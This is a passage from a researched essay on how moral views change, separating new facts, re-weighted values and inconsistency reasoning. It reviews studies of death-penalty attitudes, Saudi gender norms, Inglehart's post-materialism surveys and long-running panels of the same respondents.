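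In another example, two people hold that one must never coerce others. Both come to think of their own minds as made up of parts that want different things. One still worries only about coercing other people. The other decides that guilt is a way for one part of the mind to coerce the rest, and stops using it on herself. They began with almost the same values and adopted the same new view of the mind, but their values ended up further apart.

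Ngo uses these outcomes to redefine the debate about realism as a scale, on which we are closer to moral realism and further from anti-realism the more that reasonable ways of restating values converge. He admits that this needs some limit on what counts as reasonable. For example, someone who stops believing in souls but goes on valuing people's souls has not restated anything. Convergence would be some evidence that people's old values had settled the new question. It would not prove that there are moral facts in the usual sense, since people might converge because their minds are similar.

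The researcher Nora Ammann argues that taking a stance on an entirely new situation is itself a change of values. People have limited minds and can't foresee every situation, so they sometimes face questions on which they have no view. Reliable contraception raised such questions about sex and marriage, and artificial wombs may raise them about parenthood.

Ammann divides value change into *replacement*, *development* and *refinement*. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue, as when someone comes to value animals differently and gives up meat. In development, a person adds a value without losing any, for example by coming to value compassion as well as courage. In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. Someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things may come to think misleading people with true statements is also dishonest.

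Replacing or adding a final value is value-updating, unless new facts or inference explain it. Refinement can be either value-updating or inference. If the person had always objected to lies because they leave people with false beliefs, the wider rule follows from that reason, and she has only drawn an inference. If she had no such reason, and could as easily have come to care about whether people are honest gladly or out of duty, then her old value did not determine the refinement, which is therefore value-updating. Ammann similarly counts something as a real change of values only if it could have gone another way. Mei's change could have gone another way only if she had been less sure about dogs, so her existing judgements did determine it.

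Ammann's claim about novelty is too strong, however. A general value can cover cases that nobody has imagined, just as the rules of addition cover numbers that nobody has written down. A person who objects to all needless suffering needs no new value to condemn the torment of a newly discovered animal. Ammann answers a related objection by arguing that one can explain away any change by positing a deeper value that stayed fixed. If a man comes to love poetry, one can say that he always valued pleasure, but this would not have helped anyone predict whether he would also take to jazz. That is a good reason to distrust a deeper value posited afterwards, but not one that the person stated or acted on before the change.

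When someone extends a value to a new category, the change is therefore inference as far as the values they have already shown settle the question, and value-updating beyond that point. The two opponents of coercion in Ngo's example could not infer from their rule whether guilt counts as coercion, so their answers are value-updating. The egoist's case is mixed, because his old concern for himself gives him a reason to care about people who are partly him but does not determine whether he should care about someone who is only one-tenth him.

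### Vivid experience

Suppose that Clara, instead of reading the inspector's report, visits an estate and watches an overseer flog a man. She learns how badly the labourers suffer, she is distressed, and she may come to care more about them. Annette Baier wrote of a "progress of sentiments" and Richard Rorty of "sentimental education", and a note in the *Utilitas* article *Is there progress in morality* treats this kind of account as more plausible than one that gives reason the main role. But even if feelings drive moral progress, a feeling can be a response to a new fact, a sign that a person now gives a value different weight, or a passing mood.

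Asking Clara about the invented practice again over time helps to separate the effects of new facts from those of re-weighting. Before the visit, her verdict on it was +0.10 and she gave welfare a weight of 0.4. The day after, her verdict is −0.20, which implies a weight of 0.7. Two months later it is 0, which implies 0.5, so two thirds of the re-weighting has faded with the shock. If she still puts the harm of forced labour at −0.8, her settled verdict on forced labour is −0.40 + 0.25 = −0.15, compared with +0.22 before the visit. New facts account for between 65 and 81 per cent of that fall, depending on how much of the interaction between the new facts and the re-weighting one attributes to the facts.

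Some experiences may also teach things that no report can convey. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that becoming a parent can transform people in ways they could not have foreseen. A real Daniel might have learned from fatherhood what it is like to be responsible for a helpless creature. If that is knowledge of a non-moral fact, part of his change was model-updating. Researchers could not check this by giving a childless person the same fact in writing because, if Paul is right, people can learn it only from experience.

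### Recording mixed and undecidable cases

1. Record what set off the change separately from the process. A photograph, a scientific discovery or a new word can trigger any of the three.
2. List each process that contributed, with a range for its share if the evidence allows one. A single label for Clara's visit would hide the re-weighting that lasted.
3. Require positive evidence for value-updating. Its definition excludes facts and inference, which makes it tempting to put every unexplained change there. A lasting shift in a verdict on an invented practice is evidence of re-weighting, but a failure to find new facts is not.
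4. Where the label depends on a philosophical position, write down the observations first and then the label under each position. For Daniel, that would be "value-updating, and also moral learning if realism is true".
5. If two descriptions fit all the evidence, enter the case as undecided between them, and name an observation that would separate them if there is one. In any count, report the range. If 9 of 20 converts changed by model-updating, 5 by value-updating, and 6 are undecided between the two, then model-updating explains between 9 and 15 of the conversions.

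## Testing whether new facts changed a moral view

Model-updating is the easiest of the three processes to test, because an experimenter can give people a fact and see whether their moral judgments change. Such experiments also provide evidence on the old hope that people who agreed about the facts would mostly agree about right and wrong.

### Would agreement on the facts end moral disagreement?

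Richard Boyd, a moral realist, thought that agreement on non-moral facts would remove almost all the disagreement in ordinary moral arguments. Some disputes that look purely about values do seem to depend on unsettled facts. Negative utilitarians, for example, think that reducing suffering matters more than adding to happiness, while classical utilitarians weigh the two equally. Perhaps suffering seems more important only because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest pleasure. If we could measure both on one scale, one side might change its mind.

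Other commitments seem to be ones that no discovery could change. Someone who cares only about himself can know exactly how much a stranger suffers and remain unmoved. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, found a less extreme case. Many Hopi saw nothing wrong in children playing so roughly with captured birds that the birds died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one.

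A defender of the strong claim can always reply that Brandt missed the relevant belief. Giving people a fact and seeing who changes their mind is more informative. Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, argues that most accounts of moral change cover only how people process new information and neglect a second step, in which people consult their most central values before deciding whether to endorse a view. If she is right, the same fact should affect different people differently, which an experiment can test.

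### Which facts matter, and what they should do

A person's moral view of capital punishment can depend on facts such as whether everyone condemned is guilty, how often executions go wrong and whether life imprisonment would deter murderers as well. People learn such facts from campaigners, as they did about the slave trade, or by getting to know those affected.

A moral verdict can also depend on what other people think. If most countries have abolished the death penalty, that might be evidence that a society can manage without it, or even that it is wrong. But learning what others think or do can also change people's behaviour without changing their verdicts, as in Bicchieri's example of genital cutting.

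Model-updating has a recognisable signature. The verdict changes when the person accepts the new fact, and changes back if the supposed fact turns out to be false. The change is largest in people whose values make the fact relevant. For example, the inspector's report lowers Clara's verdict further when she gives the labourers' welfare more weight.

If people's moral views change after they are told new facts, that alone is weak evidence that the facts changed their views, because they may want to please the experimenter. They are less likely to differ from one another in the predicted way by accident.

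### The Marshall hypothesis

The longest series of such tests began with an argument by Justice Thurgood Marshall. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment as cruel and unusual. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Marshall argued that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and that, if they were fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He repeated the argument four years later in *Gregg v Georgia*, after legislatures had passed new death-penalty laws. He admitted that the laws were significant evidence of what Americans found morally acceptable, but did not think they could be conclusive while the public was uninformed.

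Marshall made an exception for people who support the death penalty as retribution, whom he expected to ignore the evidence. The exception barely weakened his legal argument, because he had also concluded in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that the Constitution does not permit retribution for its own sake. But it is the most useful part for testing model-updating, because evidence that executions do not deter murder should matter to someone who supports them as a deterrent but not to someone who thinks murderers deserve to die.

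Cochran, a criminologist who reviewed the research, counts almost 30 published tests. Sarat and Vidmar (1976) reported the first in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, using 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. According to *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001), each resident read one of four essays. One attacked the argument that the death penalty deters crime, another covered problems such as discrimination and botched executions, a third combined the two, and the fourth was about something else.

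Support fell among people who read about the death penalty, but most did not end up opposing it. Those who scored high on retribution barely changed their views, while those who scored low changed theirs more, as Marshall had predicted. Reviewers disagree about how large the fall was. Clarke and colleagues call it substantial, whereas Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, says it was mostly not statistically significant. The session lasted only an hour, so participants had little time to think.

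Vidmar and Dittenhoffer gave Canadian students more time, along with a 3,500-word essay, library readings and group discussions. About half the students supported the death penalty at the start. By the end, 24 per cent of the informed group supported it and 71 per cent opposed it. This is the most dramatic result in the early research, but only 39 students took part.

### Bohm's classes and the rebound

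The criminologist Robert Bohm taught a course on the death penalty that met two hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) compared 190 students who took it in Alabama with 82 who took other courses. Support fell modestly, and most of the class still favoured the death penalty at the end. Among supporters, the fall was significant only for those who scored low on retribution. The students had chosen their own courses, so those in Bohm's may have been unusually open to persuasion.

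Bohm and his colleagues later wrote to their former students. Of 120 who had taken the course in 1988 or 1989, 106 replied after two or three years, and 69 after more than ten. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More Than Ten Years After*, report that support for the death penalty in the abstract had dropped after the course, but had returned to its original level by the first follow-up and risen slightly further by the second. Answers to questions about the students' own involvement in an execution never changed significantly.

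The students' verdicts may have slid back because they forgot the facts. Their original change could still have been model-updating, as Ruth's would be if she forgot what she had read about sows and went back to buying bacon. The first follow-up offers some support for this explanation. Bohm's team had also asked about eleven reasons for holding an opinion on the death penalty, and agreement with seven of them shifted during the course and then returned to where it had started, much as the verdicts did. But agreement with a reason such as "executions deter murder" can also slide back because the person has gone back to favouring executions. To decide between these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know whether the reasons or the verdicts changed first, and they could not learn that from surveys years apart.

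The rebound may also depend on how people learn. Sandys had her 23 students lead discussions on the controversial topics, and found no rebound about a year later. With so few students, it is hard to know whether the teaching method was the reason.

### Can facts move a retributivist?

The evidence for Marshall's exception has become less clear since the early tests. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani again found, in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, that strong retributivists did not change their views after a course. But when Cochran and Chamlin tested 70 students in Florida, retributivists were no more resistant than anyone else. Cox randomly assigned information to 362 students, and their retributiveness did not explain how much their views changed either.

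One reason for the conflict may be that researchers often supplied the wrong kind of facts. Clarke and colleagues point out that retribution requires guilt, so someone who thinks murderers deserve death has reason to care whether the people executed are guilty, but not whether executions deter. By the late 1990s, the United States had exonerated about one person on death row for every seven it executed. Illinois had freed thirteen and executed twelve. When Clarke and colleagues gave people this kind of information in a small pilot study, support for the death penalty weakened among both strong and weak supporters, although few people changed their view dramatically.

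The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lambert and Clarke found that an essay about innocence significantly reduced support for the death penalty among Michigan students, while one about deterrence did not. But as Cox notes, they asked students how much they thought their attitudes had changed, which is less reliable than asking for their attitudes before and after reading. In her own experiment, information about wrongful convictions made no significant difference, while information about cost and about discrimination against the poor did. Students who read about all five topics, including those two, did not change their views significantly, which suggests that the two positive results may have been due to chance.

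Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, likewise found that facts about innocence had no significant effect on opposition to the death penalty among 122 students. Students who learned more during the course did become more opposed, and knowledge of facts about cost, deterrence and the race of victims predicted the change. The study had no control group.

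*What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?* (Miske, Schweitzer and Horne, 2019) reports one of the better-designed comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 405 people to read either statistics against common reasons for supporting the death penalty, or arguments that those reasons conflicted with other things the participants believed. Participants rated three of the same statements before and after reading. Agreement with them fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale in the statistics group and by 0.25 in the other. The advantage of statistics was larger for views on deterrence, cost and the death penalty in general than for views on revenge and what offenders deserve, as it should be if learning facts changed people's views. However, the experiment had no group that read neither, so some of each fall may have come from answering the same questions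 twice.

Outside the classroom, American support for the death penalty fell from 80 per cent in 1994 to about 55 per cent in 2020. *Toward an Understanding of Aggregate Death Penalty Opinion Change* (Bohm and Surette, 2013) discusses an explanation by Baumgartner and colleagues, who attribute much of the earlier part of this fall to news of wrongful convictions. People had long said that courts convict the innocent, but after 1991 each exonerated prisoner received more than ten times as much press coverage as before. If this explanation is right, facts can matter far more when people hear them repeatedly than when they hear them in one course. But homicide rates influenced support about as much as the news coverage did over forty years, so the coverage does not explain the whole fall.

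### Correcting beliefs about what other people think

In Saudi Arabia, husbands have commonly had the final say on whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men were in groups of 30 from the same area. In private, 87 per cent said yes. The researchers then paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in their group had said yes, and about three quarters guessed too low.

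The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Signed wife up, among men who had guessed too low | 21% | 33% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home three to five months later | 6% | 16% |
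| Wife had interviewed for one by then | 1% | 6% |

The information affected only men who had underestimated their neighbours. The effect lasted for months, although the study was too small to detect whether more wives had found work. In another experiment, a survey company told some of about 300 female job-seekers that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working. The share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over one at home rose from 18 to 33 per cent.

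Some of the men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this in the national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Half of the lists included women's work, so the researchers could estimate the share of men who supported it by comparing the average counts for lists with and without it. No man had to reveal his own view. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who had said directly that they supported it.

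These results are about as clear as any in the field, but they are probably not an example of moral change. Most of the men already thought women should be allowed to work. They learned that their neighbours agreed, and some then acted on the view they already had. The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again. Among the 65 men who had at first opposed women working, the estimated effect on sign-ups was about 11 percentage points, but with so few men it was not statistically significant. Even if the effect was real, these men may have changed their minds or may only have worried less about what others would think.

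Their support may also have been narrower than answers to the main question suggest. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

A similar doubt applies to an experiment in *Capital Punishment in the Era of Globalization*. Lachappelle told 216 American students about the international context of the death penalty, and their support for it fell. Some may have inferred that countries do well enough without executions, which would be model-updating, while others may have been embarrassed to be in a minority. Asking the students what they now expected to happen if the United States abolished the death penalty would help to separate these explanations.

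### When the belief follows the verdict

All of these tests are used to find beliefs that change verdicts, but a verdict can also change a person's beliefs. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning shaped by the conclusion a person wants to reach. One form is *biased assimilation*, in which people accept evidence that supports the conclusion they want and look for flaws in the rest.

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. As Cox explains, the students trusted the study that agreed with them and dismissed the other, and reading the same evidence made both groups more extreme.

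An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a supporter thinks it 80 per cent likely that executions deter murder, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an opponent thinks it 20 per cent likely, or 1 to 4. One study doubles the odds for anyone who trusts it, and the other halves them. If both people trust both studies, their odds end up unchanged. If both read the figures correctly but each ignores the unwelcome study, the supporter's odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, and the opponent's fall to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. The gap between them grows from 60 percentage points to 78.

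Doubting a surprising study can be reasonable, since a person may have good independent reasons for the belief it contradicts. People also do not always polarise. Researchers gave 187 undergraduates either only arguments for the death penalty or only arguments against it. The students who had opposed it became less opposed, while those who had favoured it did not change significantly.

Even without polarisation, a belief may contribute nothing to the moral view it seems to support. Ellsworth and Ross asked 500 people in northern California whether they would change their minds about capital punishment if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Most said they would not, so those who cited deterrence had probably reached their view first. In the experiment by Miske and colleagues, beliefs about cost predicted people's overall view even better than the desire for revenge did. Cost may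 matter a great deal to people, or supporters may assume that a punishment they already favour must be cheap.

The best check is to change either the factual belief or the moral verdict in a randomly chosen group and see whether the other changes too. If people accept a new fact about deterrence but keep their verdict, the verdict did not depend on the old belief. The reverse experiment gives people a moral argument that contains no information about deterrence. If their estimate of deterrence changes anyway, the belief depends on the verdict. Miske and colleagues came close to this with their second group, who read no evidence against their beliefs but still agreed slightly less with the three statements afterwards. However, one of the statements concerned revenge, so we can't tell from the average whether any factual belief changed.

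Historians and interviewers can't assign facts at random, but they can ask about beliefs and moral judgments often enough to see which changes first. They can also ask about a linked fact that the person has no reason to care about, as Tsakas suggested for the wife with a paralysed husband. An interviewer who has only the person's account of changing her mind should ask how she came across the evidence. Someone who says that a report turned her against the death penalty may have read the report because she was already beginning to doubt that the penalty was right.

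## Testing whether values were re-weighted

Experimenters cannot give people new weights for their values the way they can give them a new fact. Researchers who suspect that people have re-weighted their values therefore have to measure their priorities at different times, or compare people with different upbringings, and then rule out other explanations for the difference.

### How a weight can change

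Social scientists most often attribute the weight people give their values to upbringing. Children copy the priorities of the people around them and form their own in adolescence, according to Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. Material security may matter too, since someone who has never gone hungry is freer to care about other things. Habit and emotion can also change how much weight a person gives a value. A man who goes to church to please his wife may come to value worship for its own sake, and Daniel began to care about hens after he became a father.

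People also imitate those with prestige, and so do societies. Nintil's blog post *Why values change*, which lists rival theories, includes the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that less successful societies copy successful ones. But imitation doesn't always change values. A student who gives up meat because her teacher did may assume that he knows more than she does about farms, in which case her beliefs have changed. If she would have copied him regardless of what he knew, her values have probably changed.

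Two other processes look like re-weighting. One is value-inference, as when people in the psychologist Milton Rokeach's experiments re-ranked their values after noticing a contradiction. The other is a transfer of power to a group with different values, which can change a country's laws even if nobody changes how they weigh their own values.

### What re-weighting should look like

Re-weighting a value affects every verdict to which that value is relevant, so it should shift verdicts on many issues that have little else in common. If Clara comes to care more about welfare, her views of workhouses, prisons and flogging in the army should change along with her view of forced labour, although she has read no report on those other issues. The inspector's report alone would change only her view of forced labour. Correcting a fact or answering an argument should not undo a shift caused by re-weighting.

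Changing one's mind on many issues is weak evidence of re-weighted values, because one belief can support many verdicts. Someone who stops believing that God forbids divorce, abortion and homosexuality may change her mind about all three without caring more or less about anything. Voters may also adopt a party's whole list of positions. The evidence is stronger if people shift on issues that share a value but no factual premise, and keep their new views when someone challenges them with facts and comparisons. The large surveys described below looked for such shifts but did not challenge people's new views.

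### Measuring weights

The simplest method is a ranking task, because people can't answer that everything matters equally. In Inglehart's surveys, people choose the most important goals for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions and protecting freedom of speech.

In Schwartz's value survey, respondents rate 57 terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In a later version, they read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and say how similar they are to each one. Researchers then sort the ten basic values into four groups that form two opposing pairs: concern for others against personal success and power, and openness to change against "conservation", which covers safety, conformity and tradition. Only the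 differences between a person's ratings matter, so someone who rates helpfulness 6 and success 4, and later rates them 7 and 5, has the same priorities as before. The ratings also don't show whose interests a person counts, so a plantation owner could sincerely have rated helpfulness 7 while giving no weight to his slaves' interests.

Trade-off questions measure the weights in Clara's sum most directly. Suppose two patients need a kidney transplant. One would gain ten more years of life from it than the other, but the other has two more children to support. If someone judges their claims equal, she counts one child as much as five years of life. A statistician can estimate all her weights at once from many such choices.

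Answers can also change because a question has come to mean something else. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting changes in answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They found the strongest evidence in a question about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, among people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so the same wording now referred to different leaders. Ranking tasks have a similar weakness, since a person who ranks rising prices first during high inflation may only be responding to the news.

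### Change or noise

People answer the same moral question differently on different days, even when nothing has happened in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Moral Change or Noise?*, because developers who align AI systems with people's moral judgements usually collect those judgements only once. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependent children, years of life to be gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

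When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

To find out whether the weights were changing, the researchers estimated each person's weights separately for each session. They checked how often the weights from two sessions would lead to the same choice of patient in 10,000 random pairs. Agreement should fall as the gap between sessions grows if a person's weights are drifting, but not if her weights are fixed and her answers are merely noisy. Agreement did fall, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12).

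The researchers also grouped people by how stable their answers and estimated weights were. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. Another 153 people had unstable answers and unstable estimated weights, and seemed to re-weight the features heavily from one session to the next. The evidence for this re-weighting is weaker than it looks. It comes from adding up squared changes between sessions, a total that never falls and that grows even if a person's estimated weights only fluctuate around a fixed point. Inconsistent answers also make the estimates themselves unreliable.

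Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Few people are likely to rethink their values within two weeks, so the study is most useful as an estimate of how often people's answers change for other reasons. One person in ten could reverse an answer between two surveys without anyone's values having changed.

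### Growing up secure

Ronald Inglehart's theory is the best-known account of how a whole population's weights might change. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008), he bases it on two hypotheses. The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people prioritise their most pressing needs, so they care most about food and safety when these are scarce, and more about belonging and self-expression when they are not. The *socialisation hypothesis* is that the conditions people grow up in have a lasting effect on their priorities.

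Scarcity can change what people choose without changing how they weight their values. Inglehart compares its effect to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. A poor woman may value bread and free speech as a rich woman does, and still choose bread because she has so little of it. If she becomes rich and then chooses as the other woman does, her final values have stayed the same. But if she still puts controlling prices and keeping order first after thirty years of comfort, while her equally comfortable daughter does not, the two seem to weight their values differently.

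Even then, the mother may simply think it more likely that hard times will return. Inglehart says that what matters is people's *sense* of security, which is partly a belief. Researchers could separate this belief from a difference in values by asking both women to suppose that prosperity will last and then rank the goals.

In 1970, Inglehart surveyed six West European countries, classing people as "materialists" if they put order and prices first and "post-materialists" if they put free speech and political participation first. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among the youngest adults. To test whether people just become more materialist as they age, Inglehart followed each generation through later surveys up to 2006. No generation became more materialist in the long run, and most became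 slightly less so. Across the six countries, there were four times as many materialists as post-materialists in the early 1970s, but slightly more post-materialists than materialists by 2006.

The shift also extended well beyond these four goals. In five waves of the Values Surveys between 1981 and 2006, younger generations gave more weight to what Inglehart calls self-expression. This broad group of attitudes includes trust in other people, tolerance of foreigners and gay people, and support for equality between the sexes, protecting the environment and teaching children imagination. In five West European countries, the share of people who thought men had more right to a job than women when jobs were scarce fell from 34 per cent in 1990 to 20 per cent in 2006.

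It is hard to think of one new fact that would change people's minds about recycling, women's jobs and how to raise children, so the breadth of the shift favours re-weighting. However, Inglehart and a colleague identified this group of attitudes by comparing national averages, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides security. As Nintil notes, wealth, technology, low rates of disease and liberal values tend to go together, which makes it hard to tell which theory is right.

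Two other findings fit the theory better than they fit a general drift towards liberal views. Poor countries with little economic growth show no such gap between generations. And the youngest Europeans, who grew up amid high unemployment and cuts to the welfare state, were no more post-materialist than the generation before them. *After Postmaterialism* (Inglehart 2016) objects to a critic's assumption that the theory predicts a rise in these values whatever the economic conditions.

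Other critics question the measure. The political scientist Scott Flanagan argued for more than two decades that it mixes concern for material comfort with deference to authority. He also pointed out that in one series of national surveys, the share of materialists fell from 38 per cent in 1976 to 14 per cent in 1980, a very fast drop for values that are supposed to last a lifetime.

Tormos's *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (2012) challenges the socialisation hypothesis. Tormos extended Inglehart's data to 1999 and estimated how post-materialism would have developed if no generation had replaced another. He found a lasting rise within generations, linked to Europe's growing prosperity, where Inglehart had seen only short-lived reactions to the economy. If he is right, adults' priorities can change more than Inglehart thought. But this doesn't show that adults re-weighted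 their values, since prosperity may only have made their material needs less pressing.

### Threats from outsiders

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to develop an exclusive morality, which gives outsiders little weight, where outsiders are likely to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Where such threats are low, people can develop a more inclusive one. Buchanan and Powell therefore reject the view that evolution has confined human moral concern to one's own group. Some water fleas are flexible in a similar way, growing a protective helmet if they detect traces of predators while they are young. Buchanan and Powell think an inclusive morality depends on suitable institutions and culture as well as safety.

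A threat could change people's verdicts by changing their beliefs or by changing how much weight they give to different values. Buchanan and Powell stress that imaginary threats work as well as real ones, which is why propagandists describe minorities as vermin or carriers of disease. Someone who wants to turn refugees away because she thinks they have cholera should relent when tests show that they are healthy, which would be model-updating. If she grew up during an epidemic and still discounts refugees' interests after accepting the test results, the threat has probably affected her weights. Buchanan and Powell draw on evolutionary biology, psychology and history, but have no experiment of their own that distinguishes the two.

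### Following the same people

Inglehart's surveys covered different people each time, so they cannot show which individuals changed. Kiley and Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey, in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. The panels ran between 2006 and 2014.

Kiley and Vaisey compared two models. In the first, people revise their views and keep the new ones, so their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. In the second, people have settled views and their answers fluctuate, so the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40 per cent of the 183 questions. For most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did.

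One question was whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been noise, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. 147 people did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. This count is a little low, because the 129 would include some people who changed for good. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Even 37 people are less than 2 per cent of the sample.

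Kiley and Vaisey estimated that, on most questions, fewer than 1 per cent of people changed their views lastingly, and that no more than 5 per cent did on any question. Where age made a difference, people aged 30 or younger usually changed more. Views on gender, race and civil liberties mostly seemed settled by the age of 18. Views on gay rights were an exception. They showed some lasting change on all six questions, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions.

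The method would miss a change that moved everyone equally far in the same direction, because it sets aside changes in the average and measures only how people move relative to one another. Part of the rise that Tormos found within generations could be a change of this kind.

In a second analysis, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021), the same researchers examined each panel separately, giving 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views fitted better in 71 per cent of these, and a model of lasting change in 16 per cent. The lasting-change model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, owning a gun and going to bars. A model in which even the average stayed the same fitted 83 per cent of the sets acceptably, so large uniform shifts were probably rare, at least over four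 years.

Four years is a short time to look for moral change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used surveys that followed the same people for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But people's answers moved by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, about enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides largely agree, because change can be common but small. They fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time, for 609 questions in five countries, and compared the variation due to people's movement along these lines with the variation due to stable differences between people. Excluding noise, movement accounted for a median of 9 per cent of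 the variation across questions, and no more than 26 per cent on any one question.

Most of these questions asked about verdicts, beliefs or behaviour. Smallenbroek and colleagues studied values more directly, following two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and another of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values continued to change up to the age of 40. Concern for others and conservation rose, while concern for personal success and power fell. But the general survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. People may answer that differently once they have a family, even if they care no more about tradition than before. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen and colleagues, 2022) also found changes within every generation of a 12-year Dutch panel, with the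 largest among the youngest adults.

### How fast generations can change a society

If adults' weights change slowly, a large shift in a society's weights has to come mostly from cohort replacement, which limits how fast the shift can happen. Suppose adult life lasts sixty years, so newcomers replace about a sixth of adults each decade. If support for a view differs by 40 percentage points between the newcomers and the people they replace, overall support changes by about 7 points a decade.

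In 1981, 75 per cent of people aged 65 or over in five West European countries told Inglehart's interviewers that homosexuality was never justifiable, compared with 34 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. By the same reasoning, generational replacement across this 41-point gap would also lower the share by about 7 points a decade. The share of all adults giving that answer fell from 44 per cent in 1981 to 21 per cent in 2006, or about 9 points a decade. Unless later generations were far more tolerant than those aged 18 to 24 in 1981, some adults must also have changed their minds. Inglehart agrees that replacement was not the only cause.

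When all generations change their views within the same few years, re-weighting is a less likely explanation than new facts, new arguments or a change in what people are willing to say. A slow shift from one generation to the next fits re-weighting better but does not prove it. To check, researchers could ask old and young people about the same invented practice and see whether they still disagreed after discussing the obvious comparisons.

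## Testing whether an inconsistency changed a moral view

Mei gave up pork because her judgement about it conflicted with her judgement about crating dogs. An experimenter can test for changes like hers by exposing a conflict among people's judgements and recording which one, if any, they give up. Many philosophers think this kind of reasoning has driven moral progress. The experiments suggest that it changes some people's judgements, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

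### Comparing one case with another

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give the fullest account of consistency reasoning. One of their examples comes from German-occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The family nursed him, but the mother came to think they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder them if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive at their door. She was repelled by the thought of that family giving Marius up. She could find no morally relevant difference between Jan and Marius, and she decided to protect Jan.

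Campbell and Kumar divide this kind of reasoning into five steps.

1. The person reacts to each case, usually quickly and with feeling. The mother would hand over Jan but not Marius.
2. She notices that the cases are alike and that her judgements are opposed.
3. She looks for a morally relevant difference. If she finds none that matters by her own lights, the conflict starts to bother her.
4. She gives up whichever judgement she finds harder to defend, or else proposes a new difference.
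5. If she has proposed a difference, she tries it out on a further case and starts again.

Peter Singer's best-known argument shows how the last step works. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must give the price of the clothes to save a starving child abroad. A reader might justify judging the cases differently by saying that the person at the pond is the only one who can help. Singer tests this by adding other people who stand around the pond and do nothing. If the reader still thinks she must wade in, being the only possible rescuer doesn't justify her different judgements, and she has to find another relevant difference between the cases or change one of those judgements.

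Many hard moral choices involve no inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother in occupied Paris or join the Free French. He could think both causes good without judging two similar cases differently. If he had chosen to fight and cared more about his country from then on, he would have re-weighted his values without correcting a mistake in them.

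### Which judgement gives way
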